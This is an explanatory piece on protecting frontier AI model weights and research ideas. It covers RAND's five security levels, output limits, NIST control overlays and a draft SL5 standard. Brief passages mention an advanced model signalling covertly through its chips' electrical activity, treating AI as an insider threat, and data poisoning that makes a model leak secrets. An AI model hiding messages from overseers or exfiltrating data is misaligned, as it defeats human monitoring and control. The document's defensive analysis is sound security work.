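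The levels depend on the scores, so they also go out of date when the scores do. In 2024, finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals, which put defences against it at SL2. If AI tools have since raised amateurs' chance of success above 20 per cent, those defences now belong at SL1, and a company that still follows the 2024 list for SL1 is less secure than SL1 is meant to be.

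### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, encrypted weights, a log of who used them | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, break-in tests by an outside firm | No number given |
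| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, restricted interfaces to the weights | Two |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A fully isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights | Eight |

**SL1** is what a careful company gets from modern cloud services and off-the-shelf products. RAND advises companies at this stage not to build their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to add flaws than to fix them.

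**SL2** is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. The weights may be stored on servers but not on laptops, though the FAR.AI speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept them on their own machines. Staff log in with physical security keys, and the company records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. RAND's main chapter says that gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems is critical at SL2. Under its detailed appendix, however, researchers at an SL2 company may still copy the weights to another server that meets the same rules, and strict central storage begins only at SL3. An assessor has to decide which version to apply. SL2 also does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

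**SL3** deals with insiders. The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. In support, RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure covers only insiders who were caught, and careful ones may give fewer signs.

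Even authorised staff at an SL3 company cannot read the weights directly. RAND offers three ways to let them work:

- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked.
- They can run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out.
- They can work freely in a sealed room on computers with no outside connection.

Checking a function is hard because even one that returns a single chosen weight will reveal the whole model to someone who calls it enough times. RAND limits the second option to 100 people and the third to 50. It allows only 20 people the ability to copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

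At **SL4**, the company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, which runs only approved code and returns only the model's answers. RAND included it because the experts overwhelmingly agreed it was important, but warned in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering. Every connection to the outside passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt directly with state hackers, and it can veto product decisions. The company also vets its investors. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these conditions.

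At **SL5**, a company can store weights on a network with no connection to the outside world or in a sealed device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. Existing devices protect the master keys behind internet encryption in much the same way. The company would use the isolated network for training and some research, and the sealed devices to serve customers. Nobody may handle the system alone, and armed guards protect it. If the service fails, the company leaves it down rather than plug in an unapproved device to find the fault.

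RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. It knew of no sealed device of the kind it described, thought some of the measures might take five years to develop and deploy, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. It had avoided solutions that depended on new research, so the main obstacle was engineering. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND is more optimistic about one part of the problem, saying that operators could build such sites now from proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such a site would help a government that wants to run a finished model securely, but not a company that trains new models and sells access to the public. Thiergart and colleagues began their own SL5 specification with requirements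 that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

### What the layers do

RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails.

RAND does not derive the sequence of two, four and eight layers, but a calculation shows why the number has to grow. RAND gave the strongest states a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting digital access to a network with no outside connection, one of SL5's main protections. If such a state could defeat any one layer 70 per cent of the time, it would get through two layers 49 per cent of the time, four layers 24 per cent and eight layers about 6 per cent.

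The calculation assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons, which is hard to guarantee. One bribed administrator, or one faulty component that every layer uses, could defeat them all at once. If there were a 10 per cent chance of such a common failure, the state's chance of getting through eight layers would be about 15 per cent instead of 6, and a ninth layer would barely change it. The company would then gain more by looking for what its layers have in common than by adding another.

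### Why limiting output protects the weights

A model's weights are much larger than its useful output. RAND estimates that a person reads at most about 100 bits of text per second. A company can therefore let answers out while making the weights very slow to copy.

A thief would need about 4.4 hours to copy a model with 2 terabytes of weights over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 18.5 days, which would give the defenders time to notice. RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests that no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights should be able to leave in a year, and that hardware should enforce the limit, for example through low-capacity cables. For this model, the limit is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 25 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

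A theft could take less time than this, because the thief may not need all 2 terabytes. A model often still works well with its weights rounded to four bits each. In some designs only part of the model handles each prompt, so a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit on output | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
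|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 100 gigabytes per year (the SL4 suggestion for this model) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes per month (the SL5 ceiling for an isolated network) | 40 months | 4 months |

A company that applies the 5 per cent to the actual size instead of the effective size could lose a usable model in two years. The SL4 limit and the SL5 ceiling in the table cover different routes, so they are not directly comparable, although the SL5 ceiling looks weaker. Data leaves an isolated network only on storage media, after several people review and approve the transfer. The SL5 ceiling is also a fixed amount, so it becomes stricter as models grow.

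RAND's examples at SL3 are less consistent. It suggests limiting output to 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but also giving up to 50 researchers a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte each. For the 2-terabyte model, the first limit is 20 gigabytes a year, while the quotas add up to 600. One dishonest researcher would still need more than 160 years to copy the model within their quota, but an attacker who had taken over all 50 accounts would need just over three years, or four months for the 200 gigabytes.

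The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly any burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Much depends on how many people share a limit. At 25 kilobits per second, one protected site could serve about 250 people reading at full speed, which is enough for a research team but far too few for a popular chatbot. A company could spread its customers over many sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit. But a thief who broke into 20 of them could take a different 5 per cent from each and have the full model within a year.

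### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3. Some wanted it slightly stricter or looser, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, with views ranging from the SL3 measures being enough against every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

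RAND scores eight attack vectors as feasible only for states, and under the assignment rule the SL3 benchmark need not address any of them. Anyone who thinks SL3 is enough must believe either that those scores are too high or that a state would give up before trying such methods. RAND's list of past victims, which includes US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, supports the view that SL3 is not enough. The list shows that organisations can spend heavily on security and still be breached, but it cannot show how often strong defences work, because the operations they stop rarely become public.

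Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. One argument for cutting is that the risk of theft grows with the number of people. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 2 per cent with 20 people, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. This calculation assumes that everyone has the same kind of access. RAND proposed restricting the kind of access as well as the number of people, since a researcher who can take out only a gigabyte a month is a much smaller risk than one who can copy the files. This seems the better approach, because it lets a company keep a large research staff without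 trusting each researcher with the whole model.

Both arguments stem from concern about lost productivity. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would slow down work, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture, and the experts' estimates of their cost and value varied widely. Disruption would start at SL3, where companies would have to replace or isolate popular software for debugging and studying models because, RAND notes, it gives users full access to the weights. At SL4, widely used machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they rely on too much outside code. RAND does not estimate the cost of any of this in money or delay. Many of its experts worked at companies that would have to adopt the measures, but RAND does not report who held which view, so readers cannot check whether those experts were also the most sceptical.

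The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most, which is a problem for a company that cannot afford all of them. Nevo and colleagues come closest to a ranking in their summary, which gives a short list of urgent priorities. These include gathering the copies of the weights in a few monitored places, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces and starting an insider-threat programme. They thought a company could do most of this within about a year.

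### What a grade can hide

One objection to security levels is that they measure compliance rather than safety. It is easier for an assessor to confirm that a company has a policy than that the policy stops attackers. The SL2 benchmark, for example, calls for managers to publicly support a "security mindset", which takes little time. Other measures provide better evidence because they test the defences directly. At SL4, a company must run software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself out, and must hire people to attempt the same by hand. If either succeeds, the company learns that its defences have failed. Anyone judging a claimed level should give such tests far more weight than a completed checklist. Even good tests become less informative near the top of the scale, since no hired team has the resources of a state's top-priority operation.

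Counting completed measures is also misleading because, as RAND points out, different kinds of attack are separate paths to the weights, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. Suppose a company has installed 95 per cent of the SL4 measures but has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly protected test server. The count would put the company close to SL4, but a thief who found the server would face something more like SL1.

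RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform security teams' judgement rather than replace it. The benchmarks borrow from formal standards, such as the US rules for contractors who handle sensitive government information (at SL3) and for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data (at SL4). But RAND asks for equivalent measures, not certification.

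General frameworks for computer security have moved away from fixed levels in recent years and now let each organisation set its own goals. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company risks only its own money. It works less well when a theft could harm the public, because companies can reach very different ideas of good security. Several AI companies had already promised to match their security to the danger of their models, without saying in detail what they would install. Shared levels give officials and companies a common vocabulary for such promises. RAND has since reused the design in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which has five cumulative levels for research ideas.

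A single grade for a whole company is still too coarse. RAND considered five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public access through the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A company might protect its public service at SL3 but its research computers only at SL2, in which case a thief would target the research computers. A company's claim to have reached a level therefore means little unless the company says which copies of which model the claim covers.

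RAND leaves others to decide how much protection a model needs. They have to consider what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether an attacker could get similar abilities elsewhere. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but says a company that expects to need SL4 or SL5 within a few years should start measures with long lead times while it is still completing the lower levels.

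## Writing controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check

RAND's five security levels give a company a goal, but two assessors can disagree about whether it meets a benchmark. For example, they could interpret SL2's limits on where copies of the weights are allowed differently. Controls should be specific enough to prevent such disagreements. A good control specifies what to protect, what someone has to do and how often, and it produces a record that an outsider can inspect.

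A control that a company can implement and an auditor can check needs more detail than security advice usually has. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to the threats they reduce. One safeguard in its table is to encrypt model weights and give access only to authorised staff. This is sound advice, and the guide is not meant to replace a compliance framework, but an auditor would still have to ask which copies of the weights it covers, who authorises the staff and how often anyone reviews the access list.

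### How an overlay works

Researchers seldom write controls from scratch, because the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue already contains hundreds. Instead, they write an overlay, which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Thiergart and colleagues use an overlay for their SL5 draft because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can adopt an overlay with less work, and because readers see only what is new or different.

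Some writers select controls by starting from threats. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, does this in its SAFE-AI report, which recommends NIST controls against dangers such as poisoned data and outside models of unclear origin, and discusses the risk that remains. Other writers start from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems where a breach would cause a given level of harm, but they disagree on which baseline suits AI. In an outline of its overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) tells developers to protect unreleased weights with NIST's general cybersecurity framework, a rough equivalent of it, or the high-impact baseline. NIST's overlays will be voluntary, and it is writing them one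 use case at a time, following a concept paper it published in August 2025.

Many NIST controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, and an overlay can fill them in for every organisation that uses it. SC-29, for example, requires a diverse set of technologies in whichever components the organisation names. Thiergart and colleagues fill this blank with the encryption devices on the links between sites and require at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. An auditor can check this by inspecting the devices and the purchase records.

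Overlays also tighten existing rules and add new ones. US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence require physically protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all traffic that systems holding weights send out of a secure area. NIST has no directly equivalent requirements for building such rooms, so Thiergart and colleagues took theirs from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on secure facilities.

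The last step is to decide what evidence would show that a control works. Auditors can read documents, interview staff or test the safeguard itself, and a test is usually the most convincing. Thiergart and colleagues describe a test for AI chips. Before accepting a delivery, the company checks a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read a chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects software without a valid signature. But their draft does not list the evidence needed for each control, so an auditor using it would have to design most of the tests.

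An overlay can be too precise or too vague. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, places security requirements between broad principles and detailed rules. One reason is that nobody yet knows how feasible many AI-specific attacks are or how well the defences work, so a detailed control may require the wrong measure. But if the overlay leaves a value for the company to fill in, an auditor can only hold the company to the value it chose.

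### One control from threat to evidence

Extra, less secure copies of the weights are a good example because the threat is simple and a company can act on it soon. RAND scored attacks on these copies 3 for criminal syndicates and insiders and 5 for states. In 2024, RAND listed moving copies onto a few monitored systems first among its priorities for companies. None of the measures on that list was in wide use yet.

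NIST's catalogue has a control for this, CM-12, on the location of information. An organisation documents where specified information is, which systems store or process it and who can reach those systems. An optional addition calls for automated tools that search for the information. Thiergart and colleagues do not include CM-12, since their draft covers only measures with long lead times. An overlay for weights might fill it in like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

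1. The control covers every set of weights from a designated model, including snapshots saved during training, rounded and fine-tuned versions, backups, and disks awaiting disposal.
2. Weights may exist only on storage systems that the company has listed in a register, with a named owner for each copy.
3. Automated tools search every other system once a week for files that look like weights.
4. Staff move or delete an unregistered copy within one day and find out how it got there.
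5. Two people approve every new copy.

The definition in item 1 matters most, because a company that protected only the finished model could overlook a rounded copy that is still usable. Item 5 follows Thiergart and colleagues, who require two people for operations on weights and want at least one to be a custodian with the highest clearance.

Less frequent searches leave stray copies exposed for longer. On average, a copy made at a random moment exists for half the interval between searches before the next one runs. If removal then takes a day, the copy exists for about four and a half days with weekly searches and about 16 days with monthly searches.

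| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies, with owners and approvals | The company knows where its official copies are | Copies nobody registered |
| Search reports, with a list of the systems searched | The searches ran on schedule | Systems outside the search |
| Records of removed copies | Staff act on what they find | Copies made and deleted between searches |
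| Decoy files that the auditor hides | The search works | Copies in a disguised form |

Decoys provide the strongest evidence, but the auditor needs a lot of them. A search that overlooks one copy in twenty would still find all of ten decoys about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so a perfect result on ten is weak evidence. The same search would find all of 59 decoys less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect result on 59 lets an auditor be fairly confident that the search overlooks fewer than one copy in twenty. The auditor should also choose the hiding places, since a company would tend to pick systems it already searches.

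Even a good search can miss copies of the weights. An insider can encrypt a copy or split it into pieces that no longer look like weights, and the company cannot search its suppliers' or customers' computers. It therefore also needs controls such as limits on outgoing data and contracts that require suppliers and their subcontractors to follow its security rules.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

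RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists controls for a whole security level. It adapts 262 controls from NIST SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects companies to add them in stages over six to 12 months.

In the 2024 scores, 29 vectors were feasible for attackers of this class. The new figure differs because RAND has added vectors, raised some scores or set a different threshold for feasibility, so the two studies do not describe quite the same threat. The list has more than eight controls for every vector, although one control can help against several. Encrypting the weights, for example, makes both a stolen disk and an intercepted backup less useful.

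The schedule looks demanding, since a company that started with nothing would have to implement five to ten controls every week. It seems realistic only for a company that already has ordinary corporate security, such as well-managed logins and regular updates, and mainly needs to extend it to the weights. Proving that the controls work also takes longer than installing them. For example, an auditor needs several months of reports to check whether staff keep up the weekly searches.

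The leading companies may already have most of the controls on the list, since the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, those two companies would use the list mainly to prove what they have done, while less secure competitors could use it to plan their work. The list is aimed at criminals and insiders, so none of these companies should expect it to stop a determined state.

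### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues have a much harder target and a much shorter list, with 43 controls in 10 of NIST's families. The six of them worked with five groups of specialists on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the March draft in June, but it is still version 0.1 and still has 43 controls.

The list is short because Thiergart and colleagues began with the controls that a company has to plan years ahead. They say that SL5 also needs many others, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

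| Area | What the draft asks for | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against leaked signals, double-door entrances, no wireless devices | Builders should include the shielding in the original construction |
| Hardware | AI chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering | Chip makers have to include these features before the design goes to the factory |
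| Workforce | Five levels of clearance, with background checks, monitoring and limits on access | The company has to set up a vetting operation, work within privacy law and perhaps seek government help |

The task force has a target date of 2028 or 2029 and wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. It set that date with a company close to fully automating AI research in mind. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. They argue that a company at that stage gets more of its income from using its models for its own research and less from selling access. This makes a network with no outside connection less costly than it would be for a company that depends on income from a public chatbot.

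Inside that network, the draft places the weights in a smaller sealed part, the weight enclave. Only code that the company has tested and signed runs there, and researchers cannot write and run programs interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. Each enclave stays in a single building, and any transfer above the limit on outgoing data travels on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites and list it as an open question.

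Some requirements are extremely strict. For example, racks that run protected models must weaken leaked radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power to one ten-billionth. One stated reason is that an advanced model might vary the electrical activity of its own chips to send a hidden message. An appendix raises the question of whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

The rules on clearance and room access seem to conflict. All equipment on the SL5 network sits in hardened rooms called Red Zones, which only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues describe that clearance as one for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. But researchers are also supposed to run experiments on this network. Taken literally, the rules would require a company with several hundred researchers to clear them all as custodians or have custodians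 escort them all day. A later version will need either a lower clearance for rooms without weights or a clearance process that can handle hundreds of people.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the long disclosure form that US officials complete for a security clearance, using only sources a company may lawfully consult. They doubt that this is enough to counter a state and suggest that companies may need government help.

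### Starting from the rules for secret data

An earlier draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, has the same goal but starts from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. It changes some of IL6's selections and adds new controls. IL6 combines four ranked sets of rules, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one applies, even if it is looser. If a lower-ranked set gave staff 15 days to fix a flaw and a higher-ranked set gave them 30, the limit would be 30.

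A company that starts from IL6 gets a nearly complete list of controls at once, including the ordinary safeguards that the later draft leaves out. But its security team would have to work through hundreds of familiar controls before reaching the few that take years to implement, and might start those last. Thiergart and colleagues plan to connect their 43 controls to IL6 in later versions. Until then, those controls don't fully describe SL5.

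Unlike the standard, the catalogue lets a company select extra sets of controls depending on what it is willing to trust. Two of these options are named "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", and two more are still placeholders. This makes the company's assumptions explicit, but two companies could both claim SL5 after selecting different options, so an auditor's report would have to state which ones applied.

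### Research the lists depend on

Some controls require technology that does not exist yet or does not work well enough. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that RAND researchers wrote with specialists from AI, security and policy organisations, indicates how the field ranks this work. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped choose the priorities. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof secure weight module eighth.

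The secure weight module corresponds to the sealed device in RAND's SL5 benchmark. The experts rated six other priorities as the most cost-effective, led by a shared library of security guidance. These consist mostly of documents, procedures and threat studies. Hardware takes longer and costs more, but a document cannot replace it if an attacker can reach the chip.

The ranking of audit methods warrants more caution than the ranking of hardware because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI companies. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to check whether the method favoured their interests.

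Some commercial AI chips already support confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues describe gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the chips' protection. The manufacturers' security claims still exclude physical attacks.

Another gap is that an attacker can combine approved operations to steal weights. A chip might allow one operation that copies numbers within its memory and another that sends answers out. An attacker who controls the host computer could use the first to copy weights into the space for answers and the second to send them out. Checking the signature on each operation would not prevent this. The chip could also check the order of operations, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the company could merge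 operations into larger programs that it has verified as safe. This does not depend on chip makers, but it makes the company's own software harder to write.

The sites that RAND considers buildable now only run finished models, so their software stays fixed and they depend less on this research. A site for training and research has to accept new code constantly, so it depends on solutions to more of the open problems.

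### Boxes ticked without protection

A company can satisfy every control on a list and still be easy to rob or sabotage, sometimes because a control requires something nobody knows how to do. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all outside data for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. The company isolates the data, runs automated detection and has people review all or a sample of what the detector flags. An auditor can confirm that these steps happen, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection does not stop sophisticated attackers, so a company could pass while poisoned data got through. They sensibly ask companies to invest in research on the problem, but that does not protect anyone now.

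Controls that leave key values unspecified are also hard to audit. Thiergart and colleagues rely on a physical limit on outgoing data, but they give no figure and list the threshold as an open question. They also let each company decide how often to test whether weights can leak out. A company could set a generous limit, test it once every few years and truthfully report that it complies. RAND's 2024 suggestions, such as 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year at SL4, are rough, but an auditor can measure a company against them.

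Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the requirements, whereas a government agency would certify a room for classified material. Thiergart and colleagues question whether certification by an employee provides meaningful assurance. Neither list is binding. RAND has separately studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards.

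Controls that obstruct daily work can create the weaknesses they are meant to remove. Researchers used to testing ideas interactively will find the enclave slow, and some may try to work on a copy elsewhere. A company that introduces the enclave should therefore search for stray copies more often, at least at first. It should also count requests for exceptions, because a sudden rise suggests that people cannot do their jobs under the rules.

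### Starting too late

A company can introduce two-person approval or a weekly search within weeks, but a shielded building or a new chip takes longer. Suppose a company decides in early 2028 that its next model needs SL5. If it has not already asked its chip supplier for memory that the host computer cannot read, the chips it can buy that year will not have it, because the supplier settled their design long before. The company would have to run the model without that protection or delay the model.

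A company could finish SL3's 262 controls within a year, as RAND expects, without having begun any of the work on buildings or chips. A progress report that counts completed controls would show good progress even if that work had not started. A better report would give the latest date the company can start each long-lead item, calculated by subtracting the time it takes to build from the date the company needs it.

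A company that starts early pays for a facility that it may never need at full strength. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate this cost. Some legal obstacles are also unresolved, such as how much a company may monitor its staff in California and Illinois. A company whose competitors do not spend the money has a commercial reason to wait. *AI Security Priorities* ranks partnerships between government and industry sixth in importance, partly because the two could share the cost of protection that no single company would buy.

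## Protecting research ideas as well as weights

A company can keep its model weights secure and still lose the knowledge used to produce them. Rivals who learn how it trained a model can apply the method on their own computers and reuse it for later models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the five attacker classes and a matching five-level scale to research ideas.

### What an algorithmic insight is

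RAND uses the term for a new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It may concern how a company trains a model, adjusts it afterwards or runs it cheaply. Weights, raw data and textbook knowledge do not count.

One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Someone who obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. Another example, a finding from 2022, can be stated in one sentence: for a fixed amount of computing, it is often better to train a smaller model on more text.

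Every technique in RAND's appendix of examples comes from a published paper, because a public report cannot include secret ones. Readers therefore have to take on trust that companies now hold unpublished ideas of similar value.

To gauge how much such ideas matter, RAND draws on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of progress would need about 65 per cent less computing for the same result (1 − 2^(−12/8) ≈ 0.65). If the rival would have found the same ideas within two months anyway, the theft would save only about 16 per cent (1 − 2^(−2/8) ≈ 0.16). The estimate also includes gains from published methods, so it is a better measure of the value of ideas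 in general than of one company's secrets.

RAND's main illustration is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The case is good evidence that clever methods let a company do more with scarce chips, but not that anyone stole those methods.

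### Why the methods for weights do not carry over

The strongest protection for weights is their size, but ideas are too small to benefit from it. Under the SL4 output limit, a thief would need 20 years to copy a 2-terabyte model but about a second to copy a one-page description of a technique. An employee could also give the description over the phone, without using a computer.

A company can confine weights to a few servers, but it can't do the same with ideas because researchers work with those ideas every day. The same training recipe may exist in code, an internal document, a chat thread and the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. For this reason, RAND did not try to match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight.

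RAND suggests asking how complex a research idea is, who needs it, where it is kept, whether outsiders can infer it from the product, how widely it applies and how long it will stay valuable. RAND found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

Someone who steals research ideas still needs data, engineers and computing power to use them, so an amateur who overheard a training recipe would have to sell it to benefit from it.

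### How RAND consulted its experts

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty specialists, ten in person and ten by written worksheet. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each security level would stop them. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong, adjusted those levels and asked for further comments.

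RAND's panel included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one participant listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel had reasonable expertise for judging how ideas might leak, but little for judging how the safeguards would affect the people who produce those ideas.

The scoring is also harder to check than in the 2024 study of weights. RAND describes the scores in its methods chapter as yes-or-no judgements that the researchers converted to a five-point scale, but in its findings chapter as ratings from 1 to 5. If the first description is right, a middling score would mean that the panel was split, not that the attack works about half the time. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains scenarios instead, so outside readers cannot check them.

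### Forty-four routes, many of them human

The new list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. RAND describes 38 as inherited from the work on weights and six as new:

- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- knowledge that former employees take with them
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
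- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Five of the six involve people talking, remembering or being within sight or earshot. Such methods can be enough to steal an idea, but they are at most a step towards stealing weights. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

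The experts rated attacks through people, and through other weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. But in the 2024 scores for weights, no form of human intelligence was feasible for an amateur or a lone professional. The difference makes sense because an attacker needs money or leverage to persuade an engineer to smuggle out terabytes, but can get one to talk about work at a conference by showing a plausible interest in the subject. Researchers also may not know which details their employer considers secret.

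RAND also warns about a company's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may suggest one team's secret method to someone on another team. Such an assistant has wider access than any employee, and an attacker who gets into one account can query it.

### Five levels built on separation

RAND's main approach is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into sets and giving each person only the sets their work requires. RAND illustrates this at each security level with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data.

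| Level | How the company separates ideas | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't, beyond ordinary logins and monitoring | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who gives her a summary |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the recipe's details, and the system logs the transfer |
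| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | She does not know who works on the recipe, and a security officer checks the summary before staff carry it over on a storage device |

Each level includes the ones below it and also assumes suitable protection for the weights, because weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them. However, a company need not choose the same level on both scales. If it thinks thieves mainly want its weights, it might choose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

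As a rough illustration of what separation achieves, suppose a company has 500 researchers who all know five major secrets, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking what they know in a given year. The chance that all five secrets leak that year is about 39 per cent. If the company instead splits the researchers into five groups of 100, each knowing one secret, the chance of losing all five falls to less than one in 100,000, assuming the leaks are independent. The chance of losing at least one is still 39 per cent. Separation therefore helps a great deal if a rival needs all five ideas, but very little if one of them is a breakthrough as important as the transformer.

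Sharing information between compartments makes them workable but also weakens them. In RAND's ISL4 scenario, an attacker who controls every server in Dr Chen's compartment learns nothing about the recipe, yet the summary she asked for is stored there. One summary may be harmless, but a skilled reader could work out much of the recipe from fifty summaries, each on a different kind of data. A company would have to review everything each team has already received as well as each new request.

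### A researcher's day at ISL3 and ISL4

At ISL3, Dr Chen can still work from home, but only on a company laptop that does not accept USB sticks and restricts screenshots and copying text into unapproved programs. She reads outside websites in a separate browser profile that opens only approved addresses. To try new open-source code, she downloads it in an isolated environment and waits for someone to review it before using it in her project.

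When research is divided into compartments, a researcher with a question about another team's training recipe may wait days instead of minutes for an answer, because she has to go through the owner of that compartment. The first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. She locks away her notebook and wipes the whiteboard before leaving her desk. Software compares the files she opens with her usual pattern, and security staff may check her workspace at random.

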